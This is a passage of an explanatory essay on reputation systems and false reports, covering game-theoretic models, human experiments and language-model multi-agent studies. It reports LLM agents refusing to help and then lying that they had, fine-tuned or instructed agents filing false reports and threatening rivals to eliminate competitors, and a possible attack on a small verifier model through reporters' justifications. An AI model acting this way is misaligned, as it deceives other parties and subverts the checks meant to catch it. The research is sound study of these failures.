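| Loses when the audience gains, gains with the target | Depends on the amounts | Tells the truth |
| Loses when either gains | Lies | Depends on the amounts |

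In half of these cases, the reporter's choice depends only on whether its stakes are positive or negative. An audience that knew who was whose friend or rival could therefore predict many lies without measuring anything. The few studies relevant to the model fit its predictions. For instance, people are more willing to call a cooperative person a free rider if that person is their rival.

The same reasoning shows how much an audience should discount a rival's accusation. In the donation game, a rival with no stake in the audience accuses the target whether the target is good or bad, so the accusation carries no information. The chance that the target is guilty stays at 10% instead of rising to 47%. But praise from a rival, or an accusation from one of the target's partners, deserves more weight than the same report from a neutral agent.

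But competitors in the same trade may be the first to notice that an agent is cheating, and if the audience ignores reports from rivals, a cheat seen only by competitors would go free. Ignoring rivals also doesn't protect the audience from a liar that hides its interest, or from a lie that honest agents have begun to repeat with no motive to deceive.

### Language models as the audience

Zhu and colleagues leave judgment to the audience in ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network), the system behind the donation-game experiments described earlier. After each donation or refusal, the recipient chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a short public message about the donor. Nobody checks the messages, which all go into a permanent log that every agent can read. Before acting, an agent reviews the log and its own past encounters and considers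 whether its partner deserves trust.

The main experiment had nine agents that alternated between donor and recipient, with b = 5 and c = 1. If γ is the discount factor, meaning the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now, an agent that always helps and always receives help in return expects

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

An agent that refuses to help gets nothing from then on, because later donors refuse to help it. Helping is therefore worthwhile if γ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 here, although universal refusal is also an equilibrium. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 helped every time when γ was 0.99, 80% of the time at 0.5 and never at 0.1, much as the formula predicts. GPT-4o Mini helped every time even at 0.1, when helping was not worthwhile, so its cooperation is little evidence that reputation gave it a reason to help.

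The proof that cooperation can last assumes that recipients report truthfully. Their reports do not affect their own payoffs, so they have no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. With the stakes described above, a recipient that competed with its donor would gain from lying, and the proof would fail.

In an additional test, Zhu and colleagues let donors describe their own conduct, truthfully or not, alongside the recipient's message. The table compares cooperation rates in this test to those with and without gossip, and shows the share of donors' reports that were true.

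| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip and donors' own reports | Donors' reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 36% |
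| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 71% | 90% |

Cooperation fell sharply with LLaMA 4 Maverick, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B once donors could give their own accounts. These models often refused to help and then claimed to have helped. In one run, Qwen3-235B expected the recipient to contradict it but reasoned that "future agents may weigh conflicting reports uncertainly." These agents earned less than they would have by cooperating, but they would have had little reason to try this strategy if the audience could confidently tell which of two conflicting reports was true.

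Other tests in the study are more encouraging. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to help and never wrote messages, the reasoning models criticised it in 92% of encounters, and donors became much less willing to help it. The test shows that gossip can isolate a cheat, but because the accusations were true, it doesn't show whether an innocent agent would be spared.

Zhu and colleagues report that ALIGN also resists colluding reporters, a case closer to the problem. They explain that agents identify persistent defectors through negative gossip and gradually shun them. That explanation does not cover a colluder that helps its partners and lies only about its rivals. The claim is also about cooperation across the whole community, which can stay high while one slandered agent does badly.

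Zhu and colleagues also argue that agents can filter out untruthful gossip by checking it against their own experience. Agents in the donation game have limited ability to do this, because only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did. The donor is therefore the only agent that can be sure a recipient's message about it is false. A third agent that has already met the donor can compare the message with how it was treated itself, but it will never meet that donor again, so it can use the comparison only to decide how far to trust the recipient on other matters.

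Another test replaced the written messages with a bare 0 or 1. o4-mini's cooperation rate fell from 98% to 20% when the two signals had no agreed meaning, and returned to 99% when they had one. Qwen3-235B reached only 36% with an agreed meaning, compared with 69% when agents could write. Some models evidently use the explanation that comes with a report, but this test does not address whether they use it to recognise lies.

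ALIGN also did well in a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers. With the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1, sellers offered high quality 11% of the time without reviews and 99% of the time with them. But only buyers wrote reviews, so no seller could attack a competitor. Zhu and colleagues warn that such systems could enable malicious defamation and unfair exclusion, and they call for ways to verify what agents share.

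### When agents can rely on their own experience

Agents that deal with the same partners repeatedly need other agents' reports less. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* ("MAS" stands for multi-agent system), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built RepuNet, a system for such agents. Each agent keeps a written opinion and a score from −1 to 1 for each agent it knows. It updates both after every encounter and every piece of gossip, then decides whether to keep the other agent as a partner.

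The researchers tested groups of 20 agents, all running on GPT-4o Mini, in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game. With both reputations and gossip, the final cooperation rates were 93%, 85% and 98%, compared with 9%, 19% and 17% with neither. When agents could not gossip and based reputations only on their own encounters, the rates were 90%, 81% and 96%, so gossip added only two to four percentage points.

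That result supports letting audiences trust their own experience, but it is weak evidence about how well they resist lies. The three scenarios did not include agents that set out to spread false reports, and in the energy-saving programme about 90% of gossip was positive. RepuNet's rules may even favour false accusations over false praise, because gossip can lead a listener to drop a partner but not to form a link with an agent it has never met.

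### How people check what they hear

Samu and Takács tested second opinions directly in a laboratory experiment with 234 students in Budapest. The students played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with changing partners. After five rounds, they could send one another a happy, neutral or sad face about a third player, and they privately rated how much they trusted each other player on a scale from 0 to 100.

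Each player also had five rivals. A player gained 20 forints under high competition, or 2 under low competition, for each point its average rating was above its rivals' average, and lost the same amount for each point below. A ten-point lead was worth 200 forints under high competition and 20 under low, compared with the 1,500 forints each player earned from mutual cooperation. Players could increase their own payoff by damaging a rival's reputation.

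Players appear to have been biased against their rivals. Their messages about rivals were more negative than their messages about other players, even after the researchers accounted for how the targets had behaved. This comparison shows a general bias, not which messages were lies.

In one version of the experiment, players could ask for a second message about the same target. This option reduced the extra negativity towards rivals when competition was low, but not when competition was high and players had the most to gain from slander.

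There was also no sign that the option to cross-check helped cooperation. Players cooperated 30.9% of the time when they could ask for a second message, and 41.8% of the time in the control group, where senders could use their second message to report on someone else. The difference is uncertain because each figure comes from only four sessions, and players in the same session influence one another.

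Cross-checking may have gone wrong in several ways. With cross-checking available, players used 74% of their opportunities to send a message, compared with 95% in the control group, partly because a second message could be sent only if someone asked for it. Those who did ask often received two conflicting reports about the same player. Senders also became less willing to praise players with good reputations, and trust ratings averaged 38, compared with 48 in the control group. Checking seems to have made people warier in general without helping them identify whom to distrust. It also used up a message that could have been about another player.

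The students did weigh reports to some extent. A negative message lowered the target's rating by about 5 points relative to a neutral one, while being cheated in person lowered it by about 9. Negative messages from senders with very poor reputations had no clear effect, and the damage grew by about 1 point for every 20 points of the sender's rating. Supporters of sceptical audiences would hope for this, but a player that cooperates in its own games and lies only about its rivals will have a good reputation, so people will give its lies the most weight.

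People were worse at considering motives. Negative messages did about 2.5 points more damage when competition was high, even though senders then had ten times as much to gain from slander. A sceptical audience should have given those messages less weight. Players who had cooperated more in the past still received more cooperation from others in every version of the experiment, so ratings remained useful despite the bias.

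In 2018, Fonseca and Peters also concluded from experiments that gossip does not have to be perfectly accurate to promote trust. However, *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* cites the same research among its evidence that gossip stops encouraging cooperation once enough of it is false.

In a 2020 experiment by the same researchers, people were more likely to mislead members of another group when the truth would have helped them, and more likely to be honest with their own group. The conflict of interest there was between reporter and audience, whereas in the Budapest experiment it was between reporter and target. An audience that considers motives therefore has to think about both relationships, and it may know little about the reporter's relationship with the target.

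Fonseca and Peters found in 2021 that people are good at detecting gossipers' lies but may not reward honesty. If so, an audience may protect itself without giving reporters much reason to tell the truth.

### How many liars an audience can withstand

To include liars in the earlier calculation, suppose some reporters accuse every agent they report on, while the rest are as accurate as before. One agent in ten is still a defector, and the reports are independent. The table shows how likely an agent is to be a defector when every report about it is an accusation.

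| Share of reporters that lie | After one accusation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 32% | 67% | 90% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 50% | 15% | 23% | 33% |

With one liar in five, an agent accused twice is as likely to be innocent as guilty, but an audience that doesn't know how common liars are will believe that guilt is 88% likely. An audience that does know can allow for lies by waiting for more reports, but this also weakens true accusations, so defectors benefit from lies about other agents.

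The table also assumes that liars choose their targets independently. If three liars agree to accuse the same agent, an audience that thinks 10% of reporters lie will put the chance of guilt at 90%, even if the target is honest. Lies are easiest to discount when they are scattered across many targets, but a reporter that wants to remove a competitor has no reason to scatter them.

Direct experience is a better defence because a liar cannot fake it. Suppose cooperators treat a partner well nine times in ten and defectors one time in ten. After two independent accusations from honest reporters, the chance that the target is a defector is 88% for an agent that has never dealt with it and 44% for an agent that has had one good encounter with it. Long-standing customers can therefore ignore much slander, but strangers, who most need reputation systems, have no experience to rely on.

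Audiences also learn from experience which reporters to distrust. An agent discovers that an accusation was false by dealing with the target anyway and finding that it behaves well. If everyone who hears the accusation avoids the target, nobody discovers the lie, and the liar's record stays clean. Some agents must therefore risk dealing with accused partners, but each would prefer that another agent do it.

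Competition between targets creates a further problem, which better reasoning by the audience does not solve. Suppose a customer is choosing between two sellers that offer the same service at the same price. It knows nothing about one seller, so it puts the chance that this seller is a cheat at 10%. It has heard one accusation against the other and, knowing that a fifth of reporters lie, correctly puts the chance at 25%. The accused seller is probably honest, but the customer still does better to buy from its competitor. The accused seller could win the sale only if the customer discounted the accusation entirely, or if the seller offered something its competitor did not.

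## The case for making false reports costly

Even an audience that weighs an accusation correctly may turn to the target's competitor. Another remedy is therefore to deter agents from making false accusations by ensuring that they lose more from lying than they gain.

### How large a penalty must be

Suppose a lie is worth g to a reporter. A verifier exposes the lie with probability d, and the reporter then pays a penalty F. Lying loses money on average if

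d × F > g.

If a lie gains the reporter g = 5 and the chance of exposure is d = 0.25, the penalty F must exceed 20 to deter it. If exposure also cancels the gain, because the customers go back to the target, a penalty above 15 is enough. In the market version of the 20-donor example, a reporter that won over all eight customers gained 24. At the same chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed 96, which is more than the 60 that an agent in good standing could expect from all 20 donors.

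Few agents have that much to lose. If the most a system can take from a reporter is 10, a lie that gains the reporter 5 is worth telling whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. A reporter may also avoid the penalty by abandoning its account and opening another. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, points out that harsher penalties make this more tempting, so they work only if new identities cost something or start with low standing. Otherwise, a party with many Sybil identities (accounts that pass as independent agents) can discard one after each lie.

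Verifiers also make mistakes. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true reports and the penalty for a rejected report is 20, an honest reporter loses an average of 1 per report. That may be enough to stop it from reporting if it gains nothing by doing so.

### Fees, deposits and lost credibility

The simplest penalty is a fee on every report. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that Prost cites as an example, takes one reputation point from a user who votes against an answer. Nobody has to verify the reports, but the fee is the same for true and false ones. To deter a lie worth 5 to the reporter, the fee must exceed 5, and an honest reporter then loses the same amount. Small fees can limit careless reports, but they will not stop a reporter with a lot to gain.

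With a deposit, the reporter hands over F in advance and gets it back unless its report turns out to be false, so a liar cannot avoid the penalty by leaving. The designer must then decide who receives a lost deposit. Giving it to the target would make up for the harm, but it would also give agents a reason to provoke false accusations. It would let two partners move reputation from one account to another by having one of them lose on purpose. In Prost's design, called MagMell, the system destroys lost deposits so that nobody profits from another participant's loss.

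A system can also give less weight to a reporter's future reports if its past ones proved false. This penalizes a reporter only if it wants others to believe it later. A rival that needs just one lie to remove a competitor loses little, and a new account starts with its credibility intact. However, the penalty is gentler on honest reporters, since one that makes a mistake loses some influence but can keep trading.

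### Paying for honest reports when nobody can check

Deposits and credibility penalties work only if someone can find out whether a report was true. Often nobody can, because only two agents saw what happened. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) showed that a system can still reward honesty by comparing one agent's report with another's, a method called peer prediction.

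Each report implies a prediction about what another reporter will say, and the method pays the reporter according to how accurate that prediction is, rather than simply for agreeing. It calculates the payment with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster earns most on average by stating the probability it actually believes.

The numbers used earlier for sceptical audiences show how this works. One agent in ten is a defector, and honest reporters accuse 80% of defectors and 10% of cooperators. If one reporter has found an agent to be bad, the chance that a second, independent reporter will accuse it is 43%. If the first has found it to be good, the chance is 12%. The system therefore treats an accusation as a prediction of 43% and a favourable report as a prediction of 12%. One suitable payment is

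1 − (x − p)²,

where p is the prediction and x is 1 if the second reporter accuses the agent and 0 if it does not. The table shows what the first reporter can expect to earn if the second is honest.

| What the first reporter found | Payment for accusing | Payment for a favourable report |
|---|---|---|
| Bad conduct | 0.755 | 0.657 |
| Good conduct | 0.799 | 0.897 |

Honest reporting pays about 0.098 more than lying in both rows. That is far too little to deter a lie worth 5, but the system can multiply all payments by the same number, and a multiplier just above 51 would be enough here. Miller and colleagues also propose scaling the payments so that reporters find it worthwhile to put effort into their reports.

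Someone has to fund these payments. In an earlier version of the scheme, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) balanced the budget by charging each payment to a participant other than the one whose report served as the comparison. If the comparison reporter had to pay, it could change its own report to reduce the bill.

Peer prediction has equilibria other than honesty. In the example, if every reporter accuses everyone, each earns 0.67, and a reporter that instead gives a favourable report earns 0.22. If every reporter praises everyone, each earns 0.99, more than the 0.87 that honest reporters earn on average. Reporters that can coordinate would therefore earn more by praising every agent, whatever they saw. A group that has agreed to slander one target also has a reason to keep to its agreement, provided the system compares its members' reports only with one another.

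### Buying and selling reports

Calculating these payments requires knowing how common defectors are and how accurate reporters are. *An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism* (Jurca and Faltings, 2003) proposed a simpler scheme that does not require this information. Broker agents sell reputation information to agents about to deal with a partner and buy a report from them afterwards. A broker pays a fixed price for the report if it matches the next report about the same partner, and nothing otherwise.

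A plain reward for agreement would fail in the peer prediction example, because a reporter that has found bad conduct expects only a 43% chance that the next reporter will accuse the same agent. It would earn more by praising that agent. Jurca and Faltings avoid this problem by assuming that agents tend to repeat what they did last time. Their agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners. Under their simulation's settings, an agent that has just cooperated has an 88% chance of cooperating in its next game, and one that has just defected has a 60% chance of defecting again. If the next report is honest, the table therefore gives the chance that the broker pays.

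| What the partner did | Chance of payment for the truth | Chance of payment for a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 88% | 12% |
| Defected | 60% | 40% |

A false accusation reduces a reporter's expected payment by 76% of the price of a report. The price would have to be about 6.6 to offset a gain of 5 from lying. However, brokers pay in a separate currency that agents can use only to buy reputation information. A liar that runs out of this currency loses access to the service but keeps any customers it has won by lying.

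The scheme works only if both chances of repetition are above one half. Jurca and Faltings also prove that no payment rule can work if past actions do not influence an agent's behaviour and reporters know how likely it is to cooperate. For instance, if an agent cooperates 90% of the time whatever it did before, a partner it has just cheated still expects the next report to be favourable. Any payment based on later reports therefore gives the cheated partner as much reason to praise the agent as a well-treated partner has.

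Under the scheme, truthful reports earn more than false ones as long as fewer than half of all reports are false. Jurca and Faltings tested this with 5,000 agents and ten brokers over about 1,000 games per agent. A tenth of the agents always lied and another tenth lied half the time. Both groups eventually ran out of reputation money, while truthful agents accumulated it. Using reputation information also prevented about 40% of the interactions in which one side would have defected.

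Collusion is again a weakness. Jurca and Faltings acknowledge that two agents are enough to defeat the scheme, because one can raise the other's reputation with fake reports. The broker also can check an accusation only against the report of the next agent that deals with the target, so a false accusation that frightens everyone away is never checked.

### False reports by language-model agents

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, July 2026) tests penalties on language models that have a reason to accuse one another. Ye and Steinhardt built three simulated environments in which agents must follow written rules and can report anyone who breaks them. An agent removed from the system stops receiving rewards.

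In the first environment, 16 to 64 agents write advertisements for different products, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourites. In the second, 16 to 64 agents run chatbot services and compete in pairs to answer a user's request better. In the third, 4 to 20 agents fish in a lake whose stock regrows but can collapse if overfished. Ye and Steinhardt adapted the rules from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and terms, and a United Nations code for responsible fishing.

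Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad. Some of the bad agents were models that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to advertising, fishing or reporting. Their good counterparts had the same amount of extra training on good advice and secure code. Other bad agents had no such training, but their instructions told them to win at any cost. Some of these instructions also hinted that the agent could use the rules to eliminate competitors, and the most explicit version told it to invent reasons to report them.

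Each setting had eight runs of 15 rounds, with different random seeds. At first, any report removed its target. A separate language model judged afterwards which agents had broken the rules, and it agreed with a more expensive judge on 81% to 89% of agents. Ye and Steinhardt count a report as false if this judge found no violation by the target, so their figures include honest mistakes as well as lies.

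In the advertising and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned bad agents filed mostly false reports, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents stated their motive in their written reasoning. One marketing agent that reported a direct competitor wrote that "it's always good to eliminate competition." No good agent reasoned this way. A few bad agents also sent private messages threatening rivals or asking others to report them.

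In the fishery, the same fine-tuned models filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to incentives. An advertiser or chatbot gains when any competitor is removed, even one that follows the rules. A fisher gains most when agents that overfish are removed, because they threaten the stock it depends on, so it benefits from reporting them truthfully.

More frequent rule-breaking, which would make even careless accusations often right, does not seem to explain the fishery's more accurate reports. In the transcripts that Ye and Steinhardt sampled to test their judge, it found violations by 55% of agents in the fishery and 56% in the chatbot environment, where the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly false. But violations may have been easier to identify in the fishery, because fishers could see what every other agent had caught.

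In the advertising and chatbot environments, agents with aggressive instructions filed somewhat more false reports than good agents when told only to win. They approached the level of the fine-tuned models only when the instructions hinted at abusing the rules. In the fishery, they made false reports much more often than the fine-tuned models, even without a hint, and eliminated most of the fishers within three rounds.

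Ye and Steinhardt used versions of Qwen3-Next for their main experiments and found the same split between environments with GPT-OSS-120B. In the advertising environment, doubling the fine-tuning data to 20,000 examples led bad agents to make more false reports and good agents to make more accurate ones. Changing the number of competitors had no clear effect.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms for deciding what happens after a report.

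Under Naive, the mechanism described above, any report removes the target. Under Checked, a small language model verifies reports. It reads the rules, the target's actions over the last three rounds and the reporter's stated reason, then gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Only a score of 1 removes the target. A liar whose report fails faces no penalty and can try again in the next round, so F is still zero.

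Backfire adds a penalty by removing the reporter if the verifier rejects its report. A liar loses all its future rewards, but so does a good agent that makes one mistake or meets an unreliable verifier.

RepVote makes reporters risk their credibility. Each agent has a score

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f),

where v is the number of its reports that the verifier has upheld and f is the number it has rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3. Each report adds its author's score to a running total for the target, and the verifier examines the target only when the total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to start a check, while reporters with lower scores need support from others or must report the same target several times. After the check, the system updates the scores of all the reporters that contributed and sets the target's total back to zero.

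A liar can protect its score under RepVote by mixing lies with true reports. EscRepVote makes this harder by increasing the penalty for each successive false report. The first counts k times as much as a true report, the second 2k times and the third 3k times, which gives

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × f(f + 1)/2).

Ye and Steinhardt mostly use k = 3. The table shows how the two formulas score reporters with different records.

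| Reports upheld | Reports rejected | Score under RepVote | Score under EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

The last reporter's score is 12/23 (about 0.52) under RepVote and 12/178 (about 0.07) under EscRepVote. It can start a check by itself by reporting the same target in two rounds under RepVote, but it needs ten rounds under EscRepVote. If every false report counted three times as much as a true one, with no increase for repeated false reports, its score would be 0.28.

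After one false report, a reporter needs two true ones to regain its starting score under RepVote and six under EscRepVote. After ten false reports, it needs 20 true ones under RepVote and 330 under EscRepVote. A liar that files 300 reports and never lets its score fall below 2/3 can include 100 false ones under RepVote but only nine under EscRepVote. These limits apply to one reporter facing a verifier that makes no mistakes. Ye and Steinhardt warn that liars who coordinate, or who adjust their behaviour to their current score, may still defeat the mechanism.

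In an open system, a liar with a score of 0.07 could also open a new account, receive the newcomer's score of 2/3, and immediately have enough credibility to start a check. The experiments do not test this because no agent could join during a run or return under another name.

### How the mechanisms performed

A good mechanism removes many bad agents and few good ones. Ye and Steinhardt plot the share of bad agents removed (the true positive rate) against the share of good agents removed (the false positive rate) over the 15 rounds. They divide the area under this curve by the area that random removal would produce over the same range of false positive rates, which gives the normalized AUC (area under the curve). Random removal scores 1, and higher is better. A mechanism that removes bad agents at three times the rate of good ones throughout, ending with 60% of the bad and 20% of the good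 removed, scores 3.

The table gives the average scores for all 12 combinations of environment and bad agent.

| Environment and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Advertising, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Advertising, hint about abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
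| Advertising, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hint about abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
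| Fishery, hint about abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77. Backfire came first in five settings, and in all five the bad agents' instructions mentioned or hinted at abusing reports. Backfire also had the lowest score in the table, 0.72 against the fine-tuned chatbots, which is worse than random removal would have done.

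Ye and Steinhardt attribute this contrast to how each mechanism treats a rejected report. Backfire removes the report's author, so it removes more bad agents the more often they lie. But it also removes good agents whenever they make a mistake or the verifier does. EscRepVote never removes an agent for filing a rejected report, which protects honest reporters. But it removes bad agents more slowly, because they leave only when another agent's report against them succeeds.

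The way Ye and Steinhardt label agents may also put Backfire at a disadvantage. An agent counts as bad if the judge finds that it broke a rule. In the advertising environment, the rules cover advertisements, so an agent that wrote honest advertisements but lied about its rivals could count as good. Removing it would then lower Backfire's score.

Small differences between the scores mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt repeated some tests of EscRepVote with four seeds instead of eight, the score for fine-tuned advertisers rose from 2.76 to 3.40, and the score for chatbots told to win fell from 3.93 to 3.13. The second change is larger than the gap between EscRepVote and RepVote in that setting, so EscRepVote's consistency across settings is more convincing than its lead in any one of them.

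Checking every report can require the verifier to process a lot of text, and the credibility scores sometimes reduce that amount by filtering out reports from known liars. EscRepVote's verifier processed less text than Checked's in eight of the 12 settings, and between 63% and 171% as much across all 12.

These results also do not show that penalties deter language models from lying. The agents' instructions included the fact that a report could get its target banned but did not mention a penalty for the reporter. After each round, agents saw which agents had been banned, but not who had reported whom or whose reports had failed. The mechanisms worked mainly by removing or ignoring liars. Agents that knew about the penalty might lie less or lie more carefully.

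The share of bad agents in a group also affects how many of the removals are mistakes. Suppose a mechanism removes 60% of bad agents and 20% of good ones. In a group of 100 with equal numbers of each, it removes 30 bad agents and ten good ones. If only ten of the 100 were bad, it would remove six bad agents and 18 good ones, so most of the agents it removed would be good.

### What the verifier sees

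In these experiments, the verifier can read what the target did, such as an advertisement or a chatbot's answer. If a buyer complains that a seller never delivered, the verifier may have nothing to read. Without such evidence, a system would have to rely on something like peer prediction, which is vulnerable to collusion.

The verifier is also a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters. Ye and Steinhardt chose it because a large one would cost too much at scale. They did not test attacks on the verifier and list this among the study's limits. An obvious way to attack it would be through the reporter's stated reason, which the verifier reads. The most aggressive agents had instructions to come up with clever justifications.

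The target has no equivalent way to address the verifier. It does not learn that another agent has accused it, and it cannot submit a statement before the decision or appeal after its removal. The verifier does see the target's recent actions, which can help clear an innocent agent, but only if the verifier understands them without an explanation. Ye and Steinhardt suggest milder sanctions, such as a temporary suspension, to reduce the harm from wrongful decisions. They also suggest that a mechanism could treat reports against direct rivals with more suspicion.

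### Why staked criticism is hard to settle

A deposit works only if evidence about the report eventually appears. Prost's November 2026 study examines this problem in scientific publishing, where it may take years to learn whether a criticism is true. Prost used synthetic data to test MagMell, a system that exists only as a design. Researchers would publish papers on an open network, and anyone who praised or criticised a paper would stake some of their own reputation on that judgement.

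The system would hold the stake for up to one or two years, then count how many independent researchers had cited or used the paper, compared with the number expected from how many had read it. It would compare this result with a forecast made at the time of the assessment. If the paper did better than forecast, those who praised it would gain, and if it did worse, its critics would gain.

Let a be the agreement between the assessment and the result, on a scale from −1 to 1. Leaving aside a small bonus for informative assessments, someone who stakes an amount s and proves right gets back

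s × (1 + 0.3a).

The same formula applies to mistaken praise, for which a is negative. For mistaken criticism, the system replaces 0.3 with 0.45. On a stake of 10, an assessor who is right by 0.5 gets back 11.50, one who gives praise that is wrong by 0.5 gets back 8.50, and one who gives criticism that is wrong by 0.5 gets back 7.75. If a critic would be right or wrong by the same amount, the critic must therefore be at least 60% sure of being right to avoid an expected loss.

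Prost simulated 1,500 established authors in ten research communities over two years, with ten runs for each version of the system. The system usually could not determine whether a criticism was right. Depending on the version, 81% to 98% of honest criticisms ended without a result, compared with 22% to 82% of honest endorsements. When a criticism ended without a result, the system returned the stake, so the critic neither gained nor lost.

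Most criticisms ended without a result because the criticised papers had too few readers. The system needed at least ten independent readers to judge an assessment. In the standard version, criticised papers averaged 1.4 such readers by the time of settlement, while endorsed papers averaged 79. Readers had mostly ignored the criticised papers before anyone criticised them. Prost first suspected that the criticism itself drove readers away, but when he removed its effect on a paper's visibility, the average rose only to 1.9, and 97% of criticisms still ended without a result.

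Some changes helped honest critics but created other problems. When the system reserved 15% of all reading for criticised papers, the share of criticisms without a result fell from 98% to 81%, and honest critics earned an average of 0.7% of their stake. But other papers then got less attention, so the system ranked authors less accurately, and the correlation between an honest author's rank and the quality of their work fell from 0.85 to 0.73. Another version counted more readers as independent, which raised honest critics' earnings to 1.1%, but people who praised papers at random then earned 1.7%.

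If 98% of false criticisms also ended without a result, the chance of exposure, d, could be at most 0.02, and deterring a lie worth 5 would take a penalty above 250. Since MagMell takes at most 45% of a stake, the critic would have to put up more than 555. Lies about good papers would probably be exposed more often, because good papers attract more readers and therefore more evidence. Prost's simulation of readers and assessors included dishonest praise but no dishonest criticism, so it does not show how often false criticisms would be exposed.

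A false accusation against a seller may be harder to disprove than one against a good paper. Researchers can easily read a criticised paper, but an accused seller may have no customers left to vouch for it. Someone may therefore have to seek out the evidence. Prost suggests calling in random panels of qualified readers when a critic stakes enough reputation, so that the effort spent on checking depends on how much is at stake. A marketplace could similarly pay a few randomly chosen agents to buy from an accused seller, and charge the accuser's deposit if they found nothing wrong. Prost has not tested the panels, and a seller that cheats only some of its customers might still pass such a check.

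## The case for recording who reports and on what evidence

Penalties for false reports and sceptical audiences both depend on provenance, the record of who made a report, from what interaction and on what evidence. A system can take a deposit only from a reporter it can identify, and an audience can treat two accusations as separate evidence only if it knows that two parties made them. If every report carried this record, any agent could inspect it before deciding how much to trust the report.

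### What a record can establish

Suppose a buyer agent reports that a seller took payment for a translation and delivered gibberish. A full record would establish four facts.

1. **The report comes from a known key.** The buyer signs the report with a private key, and anyone can check the signature against the matching public key. This rules out forgery, so a rival cannot publish the complaint in the buyer's name. A thief who steals the key still can.
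2. **The key belongs to an accountable party.** Some person or company stands to lose if the report proves false. This prevents one operator from posing as many reporters, and it prevents a punished reporter from returning under a new name. A signature cannot establish it, so someone has to vouch for the link between the key and its owner.
3. **The reporter did deal with the target.** A payment receipt or a task agreement signed by both sides would be enough. This rules out complaints from rivals that never bought anything, but it also excludes honest bystanders who saw a fraud.
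4. **The evidence has not changed.** The buyer publishes a hash of its log, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The buyer then cannot doctor the log later, although it could have doctored the log before computing the hash. If the seller signs each translation it delivers, the buyer cannot substitute a worse one at any stage.

Developers are building these pieces separately. *Composition Note*, by Wu, Zwicker and Merlini, describes one standard for an agent's identity, another for its commitments and a third for how anyone can verify those commitments.

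### Ten accusations from one operator

Of the four facts, the link to an accountable party matters most for an audience that counts accusations, because one operator can create ten Sybil identities and accuse the same target from each.

The earlier figures show how misleading this can be. One agent in ten is a defector, honest reporters accuse 80% of defectors and 10% of cooperators, and a fifth of reporters accuse everyone. Suppose also that if an operator is a liar, all of its agents lie, and that otherwise each agent reports honestly on its own encounter. The table gives the chance that an agent is a defector when every report about it is an accusation.

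| Number of accusations | Each from a different operator | All from one operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 28% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 14% |

Ten accusations from one operator are weaker evidence than a single accusation. If an honest operator's agents dealt with a defector ten times, at least one dealing would go well in 89% of cases, so ten bad reports out of ten suggest that the operator is lying. Counting all of an operator's accusations as one is a rough rule, but it is far more accurate than counting them separately. An audience that cannot see that the accusations come from the same operator will be almost certain that the target is guilty.

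### Why cheap names protect liars

A reporter can also escape its record by taking a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what happens when players can easily change their identities. Much cooperation can survive if newcomers have to accept poor treatment from established players, because a cheat that takes a new name then has to go through that treatment again. Treating newcomers better would be preferable, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than this one. Their proof applies to a large population of randomly matched players who have finite lives and occasionally make mistakes.

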